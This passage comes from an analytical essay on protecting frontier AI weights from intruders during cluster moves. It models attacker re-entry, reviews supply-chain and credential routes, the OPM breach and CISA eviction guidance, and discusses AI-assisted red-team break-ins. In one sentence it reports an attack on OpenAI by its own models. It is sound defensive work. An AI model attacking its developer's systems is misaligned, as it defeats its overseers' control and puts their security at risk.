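Engineers also copy a lot of software and data into a new cluster. An altered item can normally give an intruder access to a machine only if it can run code, so the main question about each item is whether it can.

| Import | Can it run code? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Container images (programs packaged with the files they need) | Yes | The cluster runs the packaged programs, including any altered ones. |
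| Libraries | Yes | The training program runs library code with its own permissions. |
| Deployment scripts | Yes | They often run with permission to create machines and accounts. |
| Datasets | Normally no | Text and images are only data, but a loading script that comes with them is a program. |
| Earlier model checkpoints | Depends on the format | Files in Python's pickle format can run code as they load. The safetensors format stores numbers and labels only. |

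Container images are probably the best hiding place of the five. An image may include an interpreter and hundreds of libraries, and an engineer who needs a job to run on the first day has good reason to reuse the exact image that worked on the old cluster. Each line of a deployment script is more dangerous, but the scripts are short enough for people to read.

Mandiant found that another suspected Chinese group, UNC3886, had similarly put a backdoor into the kind of package that administrators use to install software on VMware hosts, the machines that run virtual machines. An administrator who reused such a package on new hosts would have installed the backdoor there too, though Mandiant does not report that anyone did.

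Data is safer than software, but the program that reads it may have a flaw that an attacker can use. The Barracuda intrusions started this way. The attachments were TAR files, which bundle many files into one, and the device's software ran part of a file's name as a command when it should have treated the name as plain text. Engineers often pack training data into TAR files too.

An intruder could also alter a dataset or a checkpoint to change how the next model behaves. That would be a serious attack, but it would not by itself let the intruder copy the weights.

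### How hard this route is for an attacker

Defenders can make all of this difficult. A developer can have people review the source code, build it on two separately managed systems, and compare the results. If an intruder controls only one of the systems and tampers with its build, the results won't match. For compilers, the developer can also use Wheeler's check or choose a language that avoids the problem. Cox, who led work on the Go language, explains that Go's compiler never has to compile itself. Anyone can start from an old version written in C and build each later version in turn, so a change that exists only in the compiler's executable won't carry over into the new build.

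Digital signatures help too, but they only show who produced the software. They could not stop the SolarWinds backdoor, because it came in genuine updates. Signatures are more useful when the developer compares independent builds first, because it then signs software it has already checked.

The attacker also has to guess which items engineers will copy and whether the new environment will run them in the same way, because an alteration is useless otherwise. UNC4841 could guess well because all customers' devices worked alike and all customers had the same reason to restore a backup, but it still needed detailed knowledge of how separate parts of the device handled files. Outsiders have no copy of a developer's cluster to practise on, although an intruder who has been inside for months may know it well.

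Cox wrote that no one needs Thompson's method, because there are far simpler ways to attack the software that people download. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* still lists stolen credentials and configuration mistakes as the main ways into cloud systems, though it also reports that attackers are targeting backups and developers' tools. The third premise therefore probably holds more often than the second, since an intruder with a working key has little need to hide anything in a compiler.

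That may change as developers get better at revoking keys, because altered software would then be one of the few ways left for an attacker to reach the new environment. Methods for checking software thoroughly are also underused. Cox thought that almost nobody compares the open-source programs they install with the published source code, and a developer in a hurry to start a training run may not either.

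Firmware is the hardest part to check, because the source code often belongs to the manufacturer. When researchers found that attackers might be able to rewrite management chips through the servers themselves, Cloudflare had to ask Quanta, one of its server makers, about the firmware already in use. An AI developer can insist on signed firmware and compare each chip's contents with the manufacturer's copy before a server joins the cluster. This comparison won't detect firmware that the intruder altered at the manufacturer, because the two copies will match.

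## How quickly a locked-out attacker returns

The fourth premise is that an attacker who has lost access cannot return in time to take the new weights. A developer could replace every credential and piece of software and still lose its next model to an attacker who breaks in again. The new weights stay worth stealing until better models make them obsolete, so if generations come every six months, the attacker has roughly half a year to return.

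### A game of silent takeovers

The contest resembles a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues analysed in *FlipIt* (2013). Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a company's whole network. Each can take control by pressing a button, but neither can see the other's presses, so a player finds out who was in control only by pressing. Every press takes effort. It represents a successful break-in by the attacker or a countermeasure by the defender, such as replacing every password and reinstalling all the critical servers.

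In the simplest version, both players press at regular intervals from a random starting point, and neither knows the other's timing. Let the defender reset the system every D months and the attacker break in every A months. If the defender is at least as fast as the attacker, the chance that a break-in falls between one reset and the next is D/A. It is equally likely to come at any point in that interval, so the attacker then has control for half of it on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

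D/A × 1/2 = D/2A.

If a defender resets every 6 months and an attacker breaks in every 12, the attacker has control 6/24, or 25 percent, of the time. By the same reasoning, if the attacker breaks in more often than the defender resets, the defender has control A/(2D) of the time, where A is the number of months between break-ins and D is the number between resets. If the attacker breaks in every 3 months, the defender has control 3/12, or 25 percent, of the time and the attacker has control the other 75 percent.

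Frequent resets can also make an attacker give up. If a break-in costs as much as k months of control are worth, the attacker loses on average when resets are less than 2k months apart. Resets every six months would therefore deter an attacker only if a break-in cost more than three months of control was worth. To a state that wants a frontier model, three months of control inside a leading developer would probably be worth far more than a break-in costs.

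These results change if the attacker learns when the last reset happened. Van Dijk and colleagues found that resets at regular intervals then work badly, because the attacker can break in just after each one and keep control until the next. An AI developer's moves to new clusters and codebases are hard to hide, because contracts and launch announcements reveal some of them, and an intruder whose stolen login stops working knows that something has changed.

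In the game, the defender's remedy is to reset at random times. Suppose both players press every six months on average. If the resets are regular, an attacker who doesn't know the timing has control half the time, and one who does can have it almost all the time. If the resets come at random, with the same chance on any day, van Dijk and colleagues' formula gives the attacker control 1 − 1/e of the time, or 63 percent, whether or not the attacker knows when the last reset was. A developer could replace signing keys at random times, though it cannot open data centers that way.

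The game makes defense easier than it is in reality, because every reset works completely. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledged that real "moves do not always succeed" and suggested a version in which each press works only with some probability. As an example of a partial reset, they noted that patching a machine does not remove an attacker who got in through an unknown flaw, but reinstalling its software does. A new cluster that accepts logins from the old identity provider is also a partial reset.

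### When some access survives the reset

A simple model can include resets that fail. Let *s* be the chance that an attacker's access survives a generation change, and *r* the chance that an attacker who starts a generation without access gains it before the next one. Let *p* be the long-run share of generations the attacker reaches.

An attacker can reach a generation in two ways. They may have reached the previous one and kept their access, which has probability *ps*. Otherwise they start the generation locked out, with probability 1 − *ps*, and have a chance *r* of breaking in. So

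*p* = *ps* + (1 − *ps*)*r*.

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p*(1 − *s*(1 − *r*)) = *r*, and therefore

*p* = *r* / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*)).

The table shows some results. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number for an AI developer.

| Chance of breaking in during a generation (*r*) | No access survives (*s* = 0) | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
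|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 12% | 18% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 35% | 46% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 92% | 95% | 99% |

With *r* at 0.3, reducing *s* from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the attacker's share of generations from 81 percent to 35 percent. Eliminating the remaining surviving access, so that *s* is 0, lowers the share only to 30 percent. A developer therefore gets most of the benefit from a change that usually removes the attacker, and after that gains more by making it harder for the attacker to get back in.

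A clean break helps most when re-entry is fairly difficult but still possible. Going from *s* = 0.9 to *s* = 0 lowers the attacker's share by 51 percentage points when *r* is 0.3, but by only 9 points when *r* is 0.9. This partly answers a question that RAND's security levels leave open, which is whether a poorly defended developer gains more or less from a clean break. Once re-entry is easy enough, the developer gains less because the attacker soon returns.

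If the attacker has the same chance of getting back in on any day, and generations last six months, an *r* of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of return per generation and an average wait of about 17 months. With twelve-month generations, the same attacker would have a 51 percent chance of returning in each one, so slower releases would help the attacker.

The model leaves out discovery in the middle of a generation. If the company has a 50 percent chance of finding and removing an intruder in each generation, an *s* of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.45, and the attacker's share falls from 81 percent to 44 percent. The model also gives a former intruder the same chance of breaking in as a newcomer, which is probably too low.

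### Several ways in at once

Skilled intruders often set up more than one way in. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers, describes an espionage campaign, probably linked to China, that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. The intruders typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others as backups.

Backups can raise *s* quickly. If an attacker has *n* independent routes, and each has a chance *q* of surviving a move, the chance that at least one survives is

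*s* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each route has a 20 percent chance of working, *s* is 49 percent with three routes, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. If *r* is still 0.3, an attacker with three routes reaches 46 percent of generations, and one with ten reaches 80 percent, even though the developer closes each route four times out of five.

Real routes are not independent. In several of the BRICKSTORM intrusions, malware on a network device probably captured the logins that the intruders then used to reach the servers managing the victim's virtual machines. In another case, the intruders installed the backdoor with credentials from a password vault they had already opened. Routes that depend on the same login tend to fail together when the company replaces it. If three routes always survived or failed together, *s* would be only 20 percent, the same as for one route.

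A careful intruder will try to choose backups that fail for different reasons, such as a stolen key and an altered device. In the extreme case, where no two of the three routes survive the same move, *s* would be 60 percent. So for three routes *s* could range from 20 to 60 percent, and the attacker's long-run share from 35 to 52 percent. *FlipThem*, a later model, extends van Dijk and colleagues' game to several resources, so it fits attackers with several routes better than a game with one resource does.

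An intruder with one working route can use it to build others, so the number of routes doesn't have to shrink with each move. After one BRICKSTORM victim had begun its investigation, the intruders installed another copy of the backdoor on an internal server, set to stay silent until a date months in the future. A developer that copied the infected software to a new cluster and watched that cluster closely for only the first few weeks could miss a backdoor like this. If the developer had instead retired the infected server before that date without copying its software, the backdoor would have been useless.

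### How long intruders stay

Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, helps show how often an intruder will still be present when a company moves to a new cluster or codebase. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and the average for the BRICKSTORM campaign was 393 days.

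If a developer moves to a new cluster and codebase every six months, an intrusion that starts at a random time and lasts 14 days has an 8 percent chance of being in progress on the day of a move. One that lasts 122 days has a 67 percent chance, and one that lasts 393 days will span at least two moves.

But moving to a new cluster takes longer than a day. If the old and new clusters run side by side for two months, even the 14-day intrusion has about a 40 percent chance of overlapping with that period, and the 122-day one is almost certain to. Since developers often use old sites for years after opening new ones, the period when both are running may matter more than the date of the move.

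The 14-day median is a poor guide to how long a patient spy stays undetected. It covers all the intrusions Mandiant investigated, including those by criminals who want quick results and by ransomware gangs, who have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom. A median also doesn't show how long the longest intrusions last. The median rose from 11 days, which Mandiant (2026) attributed to a subset of attackers who stay undetected for longer, often in devices at the edge of a network that typically lack the usual monitoring. The 122-day figure is a better comparison for an AI developer, although it still includes only intrusions that somebody found.

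The BRICKSTORM average has biases in both directions. It describes one campaign by attackers who were unusually good at hiding, and a few very long intrusions can raise an average. Searching also tends to find longer intrusions. If equal numbers of 30-day and 390-day intrusions begin each year, a search on any given day will find about thirteen long ones for every short one.

Some of the recorded times, however, may be too short. In many cases the intrusion began before the victim's earliest surviving logs, so investigators could no longer see how the attackers got in. The average also leaves out victims who had not yet found the backdoor. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reported that the attacks went back at least three years, and that the known cases were only those uncovered in the previous four months.

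Missing logs also make re-entry easier. Kutscher warned that companies with the standard 90 days of logs could not see how a BRICKSTORM intrusion had begun. Such a company can delete every backdoor it finds and still leave open the flaw that let the attackers in. If its new cluster uses the same kind of remote-access device, the attackers may be able to come back the same way.

Dwell times are therefore better evidence about *s* than about *r*. They show that a spy has a good chance of being inside when the developer moves, but not how long the spy would need to get back in after losing access. The best evidence on return times comes from how attackers behaved after victims discovered them. Storm-0558 and the group that attacked Barracuda's devices both changed their methods within days, though quick attempts to return do not always succeed.

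### Changing systems to make knowledge stale

Security researchers have studied a deliberate version of the clean break, called moving target defence. The defender keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. The results depend heavily on the kind of attack and how often the system changes.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight analysed how much a defender gains by repeatedly randomising features of a running program, such as where it keeps things in memory, instead of randomising them once. The defender gains nothing against an attack that doesn't depend on the randomised feature. Using a stolen login is such an attack if the new cluster accepts it, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the cluster is laid out.

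The defender also gains nothing if the attacker can make the program adapt the attack to each new arrangement. Something similar happens when a developer's deployment scripts copy an intruder's altered setting into every new cluster.

Changing a key repeatedly at most doubles the expected time an attacker needs to find it by pure guessing. With 1,000 possible keys, an attacker who can rule out each wrong guess needs about 500 tries on average. If the key changes after every guess, ruling keys out doesn't help and the attacker needs about 1,000 tries, so the defender changes the key about 1,000 times to add about 500 tries.

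Changes work best against attackers who build up knowledge in steps. Evans and colleagues considered a four-part key that an attacker can work out one part at a time. If the key never changes, the attacker is certain to have it within 1,024 guesses. Changing it after every fourth guess makes the attacker about a million times less likely to succeed than changing it after every hundredth. But Evans and colleagues considered the defence ineffective at one change per 50 or 100 guesses, because the attacker's chance of success eventually passed 90 percent.

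A more recent experiment also found that the speed of change is decisive. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) simulated a small company network with a public web server, an internal application server and a database. They attacked it in three ways while the network changed the paths data took between machines. The attacks succeeded 4 to 20 percent of the time when the paths changed every 10 seconds, and 54 to 73 percent of the time when they changed every 30 seconds.

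The attacks took between 43 and 63 seconds on an unchanging network, and most still succeeded when the network changed every 30 seconds. At the 10-second interval, the network changed four to six times in the time an attack would normally take. To make as many changes during a two-month operation, a developer would have to rearrange its systems every ten days to two weeks, so a new cluster every six months is much too slow.

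The experiment was small, and Farhad and colleagues calculated the success rates partly by multiplying the chances that the attacker's scans were still accurate at each stage, which assumes that the stages are independent. A data center move also changes far more than the route data takes through a network, so the comparison is only rough. Still, both studies suggest that a change disrupts an attacker mainly when it comes before the attacker has finished using what they know.

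A move is therefore most likely to interrupt long operations. In the experiment, changes every 10 seconds made copying the stolen data take five to six times as long. If an intruder needs six months to leak the weights, a move halfway through could leave them with only half of them. So infrequent moves can be useful if the developer also limits outgoing data tightly enough to make theft slow.

### What a locked-out attacker still knows

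A former intruder still has a lot of knowledge after the developer changes clusters, and some of it is valuable in itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the techniques and design know-how that make models better. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Many are small enough to pass on in conversation or read off a screen.

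An attacker who steals an insight can keep using it in later models, even without further access to the developer. The share of generations an attacker reaches therefore understates what they gain. An attacker who gets into one generation in three still has that generation's methods while locked out of the next two.

Being locked out sets the attacker back, because methods keep improving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, an attacker who learned nothing new for six months would need about 1.7 times as much computing power as the developer to get the same performance, and after a year about 2.8 times as much. These figures assume that the attacker makes no progress independently, which is unlikely for a state with its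 own AI companies.

Other knowledge helps the attacker break in again. The BRICKSTORM intruders downloaded whole code repositories and read the email of developers and system administrators. Yoder and colleagues thought this material might help the intruders find unreported flaws. Code and email stolen from an AI developer could reveal how its engineers build a cluster, which suppliers they use and who can approve access. A new cluster with a different layout makes a stolen network map less useful, but the engineers and their habits usually stay the same.

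Attackers can also learn insights from people. Experts in the RAND study rated spying through people and exploiting weak staff procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability, from amateurs to leading states. An attacker who has read a developer's messages knows which employees to approach. This is a reason to expect a former intruder to have a higher *r* than an attacker who has never been inside, though the study did not measure the difference.

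The study's main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means giving each person and system only the information it needs. An intruder can then learn less from any one foothold and has less to use after losing it. At the highest levels of protection, compartmentalization also requires restrictions on researchers' travel and communication that would change how a developer works. A new cluster can make it easier to divide up access, because engineers have to set permissions there anyway, but the attacker still knows whatever they have already read.

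### How AI changes the chance of return

Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Attackers did use AI inside networks they had already entered, for instance to search for configuration files.

The 2026 break-ins by Hacktron at OpenAI and Cathedral at Anthropic, both of which used AI, suggest that this judgement is out of date. Neither was hostile, and Cathedral's agents did not reach the weights. But an attacker who can find a new way into the office systems in a day can make many attempts during a six-month model generation.

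In the model, faster attempts raise *r* sharply. An attacker who needs 17 months on average to return has a 30 percent chance of doing so in each generation. If AI makes the return twice as fast, the chance rises to 51 percent. If AI makes it five times as fast, the average wait falls to about three and a half months and the chance rises to 83 percent.

At that speed, a perfect break at every move would still leave the attacker with 83 percent of generations, compared with 98 percent if *s* were 0.9. The same break would reduce the slower attacker's share from 81 percent to 30 percent. Faster re-entry therefore removes most of the benefit of a perfect break, even if AI does nothing to help existing access survive.

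The real increase may be smaller because repeated attempts against the same company are not independent. A defence that stops one attempt often stops the next, and every failure gives the security team another chance to notice the attacker. Breaking into an office system is also much easier than reaching isolated weights, so an attacker might get into office systems every week and still find the weights very difficult to reach.

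Developers can use the same tools to search their own code for flaws before a new cluster opens, and they have their strongest models before outsiders do, unless an attacker has stolen them. To keep *r* at 30 percent when attempts come five times as often, a developer would have to make each attempt about one-fifth as likely to succeed. That may be achievable for software the developer wrote itself. Cathedral's agents failed to break such software at Anthropic.

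Other companies' software is harder to protect. Attackers got in through flaws in software and devices in 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, more than by any other route. On average, they began exploiting a flaw about seven days before the vendor released a fix, so even a developer that installs every fix on the day it comes out is exposed for that week. AI that finds flaws faster could let attackers exploit more of them before fixes exist. Another 11 percent of intrusions began with phone calls that tricked staff into giving access, which searching through code doesn't prevent.

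AI also changes the resources each side needs, which matter as much as speed in van Dijk and colleagues' game. If just one week of control justified the resources an attacker spends on a break-in, the defender would have to reset the system more than once every two weeks to make the attacker give up. No company can build data centers that often, but it might manage to replace keys and rebuild virtual machines from clean copies, especially if AI does much of the work. In 2013, van Dijk and colleagues already saw easy rebuilding of virtual machines as one of the defender's best opportunities.

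## Using a new cluster to remove an intruder deliberately

When a developer moves to a new cluster to get more computing power, it wants researchers to carry on with their work on the first day, so engineers keep as many logins, tools and settings as they can and fix whatever stops working. But when the move is meant to exclude an intruder, nothing from the old environment, including old jobs, should work in the new one until somebody has checked and approved it.

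A move meant to remove an intruder can use the same building and chips as an ordinary move, so a developer that is getting a new cluster anyway pays extra only for the planning, the checking and the delay. Neither kind of move requires the developer to find the intruder first.

### New secrets and an absent attacker

Encrypted messaging has a similar problem. If an attacker copies every key from someone's phone and the keys never change, the attacker can read that person's messages indefinitely. Some systems can recover from this, a property cryptographers call post-compromise security. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, describes it as limiting the breach to a certain number of messages, after which the channel heals.

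The messaging app Signal recovers by frequently mixing new secrets into its keys. The classic method uses a public number, *g*, and a kind of arithmetic that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

1. One phone picks a random secret, *a*, and the other picks *b*.
2. The first phone sends *g*ᵃ and the second sends *g*ᵇ.
3. Each phone raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. Both get *g*ᵃᵇ, which goes into the next key.

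An attacker who has Monday's keys but only listens will see *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ, but cannot work out *g*ᵃᵇ from them. Recovery therefore requires that the phones choose new secrets the attacker can't see, and that the attacker doesn't interfere while the phones exchange the results. An attacker who can alter messages on the way can replace the number sent to each phone, use Monday's keys to make the false numbers look genuine, and end up sharing a key with each phone.

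The same two conditions apply to a cluster. Suppose a developer builds one with a new identity provider, but the first administrator sets it up from an old laptop running the intruder's software. The software can record the new password as the administrator types it, or wait until the administrator logs in and then create an account for the intruder. The new secrets don't keep the intruder out, because the intruder's software was running on the laptop used to set them up.

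The intruder has an easier job here than an attacker who interferes with a Signal key exchange. That attacker has to intercept every later message too, or the two phones will be unable to decrypt what they receive from each other. An intruder who is present for one administrator's first login can create an account and come back whenever they like.

It therefore helps to begin with very few administrators. If each old laptop has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 administrators brings the intruder into the new cluster is 33 percent. With five administrators, it is 10 percent. Giving every administrator a new laptop is better still, provided the new laptops are separate from the old environment. Many companies' laptops automatically connect to a management system that installs software on them, and an intruder who controls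 that system could infect a new laptop within minutes of someone switching it on.

### The order of a deliberate cutover

A cutover that meets these conditions has six steps.

1. Plan the move outside the compromised network.
2. Create a separate identity provider.
3. Give administrators new devices.
4. Rebuild the software from reviewed sources.
5. Import only data that somebody has checked.
6. Cut all the links to the old environment at once.

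The best public model for removing an intruder is CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), written for US government bodies where the SolarWinds intruders had gone beyond the original backdoor. It describes cleaning a network the organisation will keep using, so a developer with a new cluster has to adapt it.

CISA told agencies not to use any compromised system to discuss the plan for removing an intruder. An intruder who reads the plan can prepare for it, and Cloudflare's intruder looked up how the company was responding to the earlier breach at Okta. An AI developer would therefore need to keep discussion of the cutover out of its usual chat system, bug tickets and shared documents, which is awkward for a project involving dozens of engineers.

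The planners also have to work out how far the intruder could have gone. CISA defined a network as any computers that shared trust or account credentials with the affected SolarWinds software. By that definition, a new cluster that accepts the old logins belongs to the old network, even if it is in another state. CISA told any agency that couldn't confirm that all the activity on its accounts was harmless to assume the intruder held the most powerful credentials on the affected server. If an account had appeared on a compromised machine, every system it later entered also counted as compromised.

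CISA came close to recommending a clean break for the identity provider. It warned that if the intruder had administrator credentials or had forged logins, fixing individual accounts and machines would probably not remove the intruder. The affected agency would have to rebuild its whole system of identity and trust, and in many cases the safest choice was to rebuild the entire environment. CISA also recommended against letting one environment accept another's logins where possible.

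Administrators then need computers used only for administration, which CISA calls privileged access workstations. The few people who install the identity provider need theirs before they start, and the other administrators need theirs before they first log in.

CISA advised agencies to wipe machines that the intruder had altered, but said a machine might not need wiping if the intruder had only read data on it. Someone has to decide whether each machine was altered, and a skilled intruder will try to mislead them. A new cluster simplifies the rebuild because engineers only have to check the container images, scripts and settings they bring in.

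Data needs to be checked separately. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a staging area physically separate from a developer's internal systems. All outside data would stay there until it passed automated screening, and people would review anything the screening flagged. They admit that screening can't yet reliably catch data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Screening should be better at catching hidden programs, which matter most here, because ordinary security tools can look for them.

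Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before being used in another training run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Anthropic was looking for faulty tasks and ways for models to cheat, not for an intruder's changes. The exercise shows that a developer can check a large body of imports in about a month, but the checks sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

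A new cluster differs most from CISA's method in the last step. CISA's agencies had to begin by disconnecting from the internet for three to five days, because they were cleaning the network that the intruder was in. They then had to replace the secret that Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and computers, uses to issue login tickets. They had to replace it twice, because the directory still accepts tickets made with the previous secret. After that, they had to remove known malware, rebuild machines, rotate passwords and keys, and separate the cloud accounts from the office network, in a fixed order.

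A developer can build most of the new cluster while the old one keeps running, which should shorten the interruption at the end, but the intruder stays in the old environment during those months. The new cluster must have no live connection to the old one in that time, and pretraining should not begin until the developer has cut the last link. Engineers can then test the separation by trying a sample of old credentials on the new systems and confirming that they all fail.

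CISA set aside the 60 days after agencies reconnected for tightening administrators' access, and asked each agency to tell its leaders how much risk remained. It also asked agencies to stay watchful for an extended period, because these intruders had shown "extreme patience".

### A second intruder nobody was watching

In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, tried to remove an intruder in a planned operation, which went wrong. The most detailed account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee.

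On March 20, 2014, a government security team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM watched the intruder, whom the committee calls X1, for 68 days to learn what they were doing. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that X1 then installed keyloggers on the computers of several database administrators and began to get close to the background files of people with security clearances. On May 27, in what it called the "Big Bang", OPM reset administrators' accounts, created new accounts for users whose logins X1 had stolen, and took compromised systems offline.

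The Big Bang apparently worked against X1. But a second intruder, X2, had logged in twenty days earlier, on May 7, with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks for OPM. X2 had installed malicious software and a backdoor unnoticed, and was still there after the Big Bang. X2 took the background files, which covered more than 21.5 million people, that July and August. X2 then took 4.2 million personnel records in December and, from late March 2015, fingerprint data. OPM found the first sign of X2 on April 15, 2015, 323 days after the Big Bang.

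OPM chose to watch X1 before removing it because an organisation that acts too early removes only the footholds it has found. Jeff Wagner, who ran OPM's security operations, later explained that by late May the "risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone", according to the Daily Herald's *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out*. But waiting also gives other attackers time to break in. An attacker who takes 17 months on average to do so, like the one in the previous section, has about a 12 percent chance of succeeding in any 68 days. A developer that spends six months building a new cluster should plan as if a second intruder has arrived in the meantime.

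Dark Reading reports that the committee thought the two waves of attacks, by X1 and X2, were probably connected. If so, X2 may have been the kind of backup that careful intruders keep, with a login that didn't depend on anything X1 was using. X1 had also taken manuals describing OPM's systems, which would have helped any later intruder find the valuable files.

Poor records made this worse. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) cites the committee's finding that OPM's logs were so incomplete that the country will never know with certainty everything the attackers took. A security team with logs like these may no longer see activity from the intruder it knew about, but it can't tell whether the removal succeeded.

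A full cutover would have had a better chance against X2 than the Big Bang did. A new environment would not have contained X2's backdoor, and a new identity provider would have rejected the stolen login. But OPM would have had to give KeyPoint's staff new logins, and somebody put malware on a KeyPoint web server on June 5, nine days after the Big Bang. If the staff had received those logins on compromised computers, X2 could have stolen them too. CyberScoop reported that Democrats on the committee argued contractors deserved more of the blame, and KeyPoint had reportedly stored OPM credentials improperly. The case suggests that a cutover has to account for suppliers who can log in, either by giving them clean devices or by keeping them out of the new environment.

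The committee also concluded that two-factor login for remote users would have ended X2's access. OPM adopted it only in early 2015. X2 was still taking fingerprint data that March, presumably through the backdoor, so two-factor login would probably have stopped X2 only if OPM had adopted it before X2 first logged in.

As part of its response to the breach, OPM set out to build new technical infrastructure. It awarded a contract for the overhaul in June 2014, a few weeks after the Big Bang. The work was still going on a year later, when chairman Jason Chaffetz complained at a hearing of the House Oversight Committee (2015) that OPM was attempting it without fully understanding what it involved. All of X2's thefts took place after OPM awarded the contract and before the overhaul was finished.

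### What developers do now

Anthropic has published more than other developers about separating its weights from the rest of the company. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic, its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the usual ways of controlling access were no longer adequate for its AI agents, and new infrastructure was arriving quickly.

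The company reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. It set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, retired old configurations and shared services, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Retiring shared services has part of the effect of a cutover, because it removes routes that an intruder may have found. Blocking outgoing traffic makes any remaining foothold less useful, because the intruder must find a permitted way to send the weights out.

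Anthropic's August account doesn't mention a new identity provider or new devices for administrators, the two steps that post-compromise security depends on most. Anthropic may have taken them anyway. Companies have good reason to be vague about their login systems, and Anthropic says it removes details that might help attackers from its public safety roadmap.

The roadmap also shows that the company changed its mind about isolation. In May 2026, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them under extreme security practices, mainly to measure how much those practices would reduce productivity. It had done little work on the accompanying physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", and has started implementing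 an inventory of the necessary controls.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the strongest sign that it will slow its own work for security before the weights exist. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models. Six weeks is probably too short to design and build an isolated cluster from scratch, but it could be enough to finish one the company had been preparing since spring. Anthropic hasn't said which it is doing.

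Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the August changes as a first step but told Fortune (2026) that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. He said this before the autumn's prototypes and delay. OpenAI moved to more isolated research environments that summer after an attack by its own models, and it gave few details about how those environments were separated from its offices.

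Thiergart and colleagues describe a much stricter separation in their March 2026 draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Security staff from both Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse it. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion.

The design has two layers. Researchers would work on a network that could link several sites and offices through encrypted lines but had no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that had passed testing and carried an approved signature could run in an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow any theft even if every other protection failed.

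An intruder on the company's ordinary office network would have no network path to the weights. Stolen passwords or compromised supplier software would not provide one, because the network holding the weights has no outside connection. The intruder would need to recruit an insider, tamper with equipment or hide something in the imported data. A developer that moved to a network like this with clean devices would come close to a complete cutover.

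But the standard is meant for models that a company uses mainly for its own research. If the company also sells access to the model, attackers can target the copies that serve customers instead. The hardware isn't fully ready either. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to keep weights secret from the computer they are plugged into, and note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely partly on that computer's processor to do this. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and for developers to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

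### What separation costs

Research would be slower because the draft SL5 standard would forbid interactive coding inside an enclave, and engineers often deal with a failing training run by logging in and trying things. Every change would have to pass testing and be signed first. Researchers could still experiment more freely on the wider isolated network, but not directly on the protected weights.

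The bandwidth limit could also prevent a developer from training one model across several sites. The machines in a large run constantly exchange updates, and the standard would require any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates this way once a day during reinforcement learning, but they concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible. Such a restriction would be very expensive for a company like Anthropic, which rents capacity from several suppliers in different places.

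A separate environment also needs its own staff and tools. The company has to maintain two identity providers, two sets of devices, and two copies of the software that researchers use every day. The standard would allow people into the most sensitive areas unescorted only in pairs, after the deepest level of vetting. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees per site, not counting cover for holidays. Anthropic's spring effort gives an idea of the one-off work involved. It redirected about 150 product engineers and paused most new features, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of ten weeks on it, that comes to about 29 person-years.

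Companies probably mind the delay most. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of rent on Anthropic's share of the Colossus clusters is about $1.7 billion, although the company can presumably use the machines for other work while pretraining is on hold.

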